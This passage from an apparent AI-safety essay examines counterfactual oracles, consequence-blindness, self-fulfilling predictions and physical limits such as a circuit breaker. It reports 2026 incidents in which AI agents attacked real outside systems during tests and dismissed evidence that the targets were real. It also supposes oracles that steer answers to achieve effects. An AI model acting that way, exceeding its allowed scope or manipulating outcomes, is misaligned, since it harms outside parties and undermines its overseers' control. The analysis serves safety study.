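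Rubi and Johannes compare the lower left case to a person asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may pick an answer to impress real friends. In the upper right case, the oracle may reach a self-fulfilling answer through a series of predictors that each model the next, much as an oracle that imagines its own replacement does. Rubi and Johannes think this may be less dangerous than a deliberate choice, since the oracle may not be selecting the answer to achieve anything.

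They conclude that a counterfactual oracle is safer only to the extent that it is also consequence-blind. But their definition of consequence-blindness concerns the prediction, so an oracle could ignore every effect of its answer and still represent the effect of its electricity use. The definition therefore doesn't rule out planning with run effects. SilentCal's version does rule it out, because it applies to all of the oracle's actions.

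A designer can change either what the oracle tries to predict or what it believes. Rubi and Johannes consider the first much easier, since hiding some answers at random is enough to train it. They would prefer an oracle that doesn't know it exists, but removing a fact from a trained network requires tools that can find every place where the network represents it, and may make the network less capable. The alternative is to censor the training data so thoroughly that the network can't infer its own existence. They suggest that it might be able to infer this just from knowing that machines can make predictions.

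### A false belief and a real effect

In the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, its models broke into real outside systems during tests, although their instructions described a simulation with no internet access. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic found that the models had tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real, and it withdrew its earlier claim that they had acted because they believed the targets were simulated. These models were agents carrying out assigned attacks, so the incidents are poor evidence of how a predictor would behave. They do show that a system's actions can have real effects even when it has been told they won't.

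The same is true of an oracle that sincerely believes its actions have no effects. The belief may stop it from planning to use those effects, and SilentCal claimed no more than that. But a long run still adds 5 megawatts to the load, even if the utility's predictor is certain that its calculations affect nothing. The circuit breaker that disconnects the computers above 8 megawatts limits this effect whatever the predictor believes.
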